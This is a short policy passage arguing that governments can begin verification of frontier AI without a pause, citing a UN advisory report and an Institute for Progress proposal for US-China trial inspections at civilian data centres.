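Governments can start work on verification without agreeing to a pause. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that trusted, confidential ways to check claims about frontier AI could help prevent an arms race. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin with a trial in a few civilian data centres. This would put fewer secrets at risk and let each government find out whether the other's inspectors accepted the results.
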